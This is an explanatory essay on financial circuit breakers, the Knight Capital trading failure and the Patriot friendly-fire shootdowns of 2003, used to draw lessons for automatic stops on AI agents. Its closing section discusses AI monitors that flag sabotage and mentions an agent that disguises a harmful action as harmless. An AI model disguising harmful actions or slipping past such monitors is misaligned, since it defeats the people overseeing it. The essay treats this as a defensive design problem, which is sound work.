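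The safeguard covered only futures. Buyers were also withdrawing from individual shares, and some shares sold for a penny because the only bids left were placeholders that nobody had expected to be filled. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those of a few minutes earlier.

### Price bands and market-wide circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts activity automatically when a set threshold is crossed. After the flash crash, the SEC and the exchanges introduced circuit breakers for individual shares. In April 2013 they began to replace these with price bands, known as "limit up-limit down". For a large company whose shares have traded at an average of $100 over the past five minutes, the bands work like this:

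1. No exchange may carry out a trade below $95 or above $105.
2. If the lowest price that any seller is asking falls to $95 and stays there for more than 15 seconds, trading in that share stops across the United States for at least five minutes. The same happens if the highest bid stays at $105.
3. The exchange that lists the company holds an auction to find a new price, and trading resumes with new bands around it.

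The bands are 10 per cent for smaller companies and wider still for shares that cost $3 or less. When a share's price reaches a band, trading usually does not pause. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market* (2019) cites studies in which more than 90 per cent of these events ended within five seconds.

Market-wide circuit breakers stop trading in all shares. Since the SEC approved a revision in 2012, they depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close:

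- 7 per cent: a 15-minute halt;
- 13 per cent: another 15-minute halt;
- 20 per cent: no more trading that day.

The first two do not apply in the last 35 minutes of a normal trading day. The old rule's lowest threshold was a 10 per cent fall in a different index, the Dow Jones, and the flash crash stopped just short of it.

Choosing the width of a price band involves the same trade-off as setting an AI monitor's sensitivity. A wide band lets more bad trades through, while a narrow one causes more needless pauses. Until 2019, the bands were twice as wide in the first 15 minutes of the day, when prices move most. The exchanges proposed ending the double width because many mistaken trades happened in that period. Their historical data suggested that pauses and near-pauses in shares could quadruple, but they expected trading firms to adjust their quotes and avoid most of the increase. The SEC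 accepted the change but wanted to see afterwards whether firms had adjusted.

### When halts got in the way

On Monday 24 August 2015, share prices plunged as the market opened, and the price bands caused 1,278 halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which usually hold a basket of shares and trade like a share, were hit hardest. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that 302 of 1,569 ETFs paused at least once, and that ETFs were much more likely to pause if their trading volume had jumped or buyers and sellers had withdrawn their orders.

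*Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), by the SEC's staff, examines that morning's trading, and Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints its summary. The New York Stock Exchange opens some shares partly by hand on volatile days. Five minutes after the market opened, only 38 per cent of the S&P 500 companies listed there had started trading. Traders who might have bought an underpriced ETF therefore had trouble working out what it was worth.

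The pauses also slowed the recovery. The exchange NYSE Arca limited how far an ETF's price could move when trading resumed, which held back the rebound and may have caused further halts, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says*. An ETF could reopen below its real value, rise quickly towards it, hit the upper band and pause again. Eric Noll, the head of a brokerage, told an SEC committee that professional traders often stayed out of the reopening auctions, which prolonged the cycle (SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*).

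The market-wide circuit breaker relied on the S&P 500 index, and even that simple measurement was wrong when it was needed that morning. The official index fell 5.2 per cent, less than the 7 per cent needed to trigger a halt, while the largest fund that tracks it fell 7.8 per cent. The index still used Friday's closing prices for shares that had not yet started trading in New York. With live prices, the whole market might have stopped for 15 minutes, though it is unclear whether that would have helped.

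The exchanges responded with a new procedure, which the SEC approved in its *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment to the National Market* (2017). A pause now lasts until the listing exchange has found a reopening price, unless a technical fault prevents it, and trading cannot resume without price bands. The exchanges put this into effect in November 2017, 27 months after the problem appeared, even though the rules themselves act within seconds.

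The market-wide circuit breaker got its first real test in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. It halted trading on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, each time after the index fell 7 per cent, and on three of those days within minutes of the opening. Trading resumed after 15 minutes, and the index never reached the 13 per cent threshold. The halts did not prevent large losses, since the index closed 12 per cent down on the 16th, but 15 minutes is long enough for people to read the news and reconsider. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, although there is no way to check what would have happened on those days without them.

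### Selling before the market stops

Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell while they still can. Economists call this the magnet effect, because the threshold seems to pull prices towards it. In 1994, the finance scholar Avanidhar Subrahmanyam published a model in which traders bring their sales forward for this reason, making prices more volatile and a halt more likely. Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing reached a similar result for market-wide halts in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024).

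China's experience in January 2016 fits these models. The country had just introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. On 7 January, shares fell 5 per cent soon after the opening, then reached 7 per cent within minutes of trading resuming. The regulator suspended the rule that night, after four trading days. Panic about the economy could also explain the second fall, but the two thresholds were so close that anyone who wanted to sell had good reason to hurry. In the United States, the first two thresholds are six percentage points apart.

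Four American trading halts in one month, during a pandemic, are too few to show that every halt speeds up selling. But people who design thresholds should expect those subject to them to change their behaviour as a threshold approaches.

### Knight Capital and the market access rule

Price bands protect the market from extreme prices, but they don't stop a firm from sending millions of mistaken orders at ordinary ones. The SEC had adopted a separate rule for this in November 2010. Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, applies to brokers that send orders directly to an exchange. It requires automatic controls that block:

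- orders with an obviously wrong price or size, and apparent duplicates;
- orders that would take the broker or a customer over a credit or capital limit set in advance.

Brokers must also describe these controls in writing and review them regularly. In effect, the rule requires brokers to have an action gate.

Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, had been subject to the rule for more than a year when its software failed on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs what happened:

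- In the days before, technicians installed new code on Knight's order-sending servers but missed one of the eight. No second person checked their work.
- The eighth server still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched the old code on.
- From 8.01 am, Knight's systems sent 97 automatic emails that mentioned an error in the old code. Staff did not usually read such emails, and nobody acted on these.
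- At 9.30 am, the market opened. The old code no longer counted how many shares it had already bought or sold, so the eighth server kept sending orders.
- Staff tried to fix the problem while the system was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made those servers fail in the same way.

In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks and lost over $460 million. The exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, so Knight had to bear most of the loss.

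An automatic limit would have contained most of the damage. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not linked it to anything that could stop orders. The positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion. At the average pace, the account would have passed its limit in less than a second. Knight relied on a person watching a screen that did not show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

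This supports the argument for machine-speed controls, but several of Knight's failures were slow enough for people to act on. The emails started 89 minutes before the market opened. The SEC thought a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the episode. Knight also had no written guidance on when staff should disconnect a faulty system, much as OpenAI's staff had no standing rule to stop the ExploitGym run on 27 June.

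Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data. It fixed that fault without considering whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

The case also counts against relying on the text of a rule. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they met the market access rule. The review mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the order-sending system malfunctioned. The SEC established that the controls were inadequate only after the loss, in its first enforcement action under the rule. An auditor who checks an AI developer only against the developer's own safety framework could make the same mistake as Knight's reviewers.

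### The people who sign for the software

American brokers must name supervisors for their automated systems, and the National Law Review article suggests doing the same for AI. Since 2017, people who design or substantially change trading algorithms, or supervise that work from day to day, have had to register with FINRA and pass an exam. Under the market access rule, the chief executive must certify every year that the firm's controls comply.

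Knight's chief executive signed such a certificate in March 2012, five months before the failure. He certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that its controls complied. The SEC found that the omission was a drafting error he had not noticed. Eight senior employees had already signed similar statements for him, and all believed that Knight was following the rule.

So nine people had signed off on controls that did not work, apparently in good faith. A sign-off is only as reliable as the evidence supporting it. A chief executive who had asked to see a simulated order blocked at the $2 million limit would have learned that the limit did not block it.

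Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, less than 3 per cent of its trading loss, and merged with another trading firm the year after the loss. Even with so much of its own money at stake, Knight had not set up its system to stop trading when it reached a limit, which strengthens the case for inspecting controls before something goes wrong.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system whose software classifies objects on radar and helps its crew decide whether to fire. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

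On 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The device that should have identified it as friendly, by answering a coded radio signal, had a fault its crew did not know about. The aircraft's path matched the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them and received no reply identifying it as friendly. They had about one minute to decide. They fired, killing the pilot and navigator.

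The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the crew had followed their rules of engagement. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But their training taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and did not focus on recognising false alarms.

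The inquiry also blamed causes other than the crew's judgment. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, when narrower criteria based on Iraq's known weapons would have been safer. The unit's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no wider picture of the airspace. One set of identification codes was missing from their system.

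Eleven days later, two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004).

A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board (2005), reviewed Patriot's performance in the Iraq war. It found that the system worked largely automatically and that "operators were trained to trust the system's software". The panel thought this design suited a heavy missile attack, but the crews faced nine ballistic missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. Misclassifying 1 in 10,000 of those flights as missiles would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. Several Patriot units could observe the same flight, which created more chances to misclassify it.

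The crews were also out of practice at judging aircraft, so the fatal results came from loss of skill as well as automation bias. According to a US Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some of the skills operators needed to track other aircraft "have atrophied" because of 12 years of training that focused on ballistic missiles.

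The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. It wanted to keep the automation, since Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles and none of them caused damage or deaths. More control would have helped the crew on 22 March only if it came with better information or more time. Another crew with the same screen and training, and the same minute to decide, might well have approved the launch.

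### Applying the lessons to AI agents

A price is a single number that every exchange can measure, so a circuit breaker does not have to judge whether a trade is wise. There is no comparable number for the harm an AI agent does, but simple counts can catch some failures that do harm through volume. The SEC criticised Knight for not comparing the orders leaving its system with the orders entering it. Similarly, if customers have made 200 refund requests, a company's software can stop its customer-service agent from paying a 201st refund. The same count would miss an agent that sends one email containing the whole customer database, so circuit breakers are a poor defence against a single disastrous action.

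Stock exchanges also have a central point of control, so when trading in a share pauses, it pauses at every American trading venue. AI agents work through many websites and services that have no shared way to stop them. The nearest equivalent is a developer that runs a model on its own servers and can stop every copy at once. Nobody can do this with a model that anyone can download and run.

Exchanges can cancel some trades, as they did after the flash crash, but a company can't undo a data leak. Pausing a market also usually does little harm, though August 2015 showed that pausing connected things at different times can cause trouble. Suppose a shop uses one AI agent to sell goods and another to update its stock records. If a circuit breaker stops only the second, the first may keep selling goods that have run out. The shop should therefore test how its agents stop and restart together,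 as well as whether each one can be stopped.

Patriot is a closer comparison than automated trading when software has to interpret its inputs, real threats are rare and a mistake is irreversible. An AI monitor that flags possible sabotage works under similar conditions. A Patriot crew that waited risked being hit by a real missile, but the monitor's reviewers can often hold an agent's action for an hour with little harm to the company. They also face a problem the Patriot crew did not have with the Tornado, which was not disguised, because an agent may try to make a harmful action look harmless.

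Financial regulators also had time to adjust their thresholds. The price bands ran as a pilot for six years before the SEC made them permanent in 2019, and the exchanges amended the plan 14 times in that period. The exchanges must now publish quarterly statistics on the bands' performance and a fuller assessment every year. No AI company has to publish how often its automated checks stop an agent or how many of those stops were mistakes. A legislature that required such checks now would mostly be guessing at the thresholds, so it would make sense to start with a pilot and require companies to report the results.
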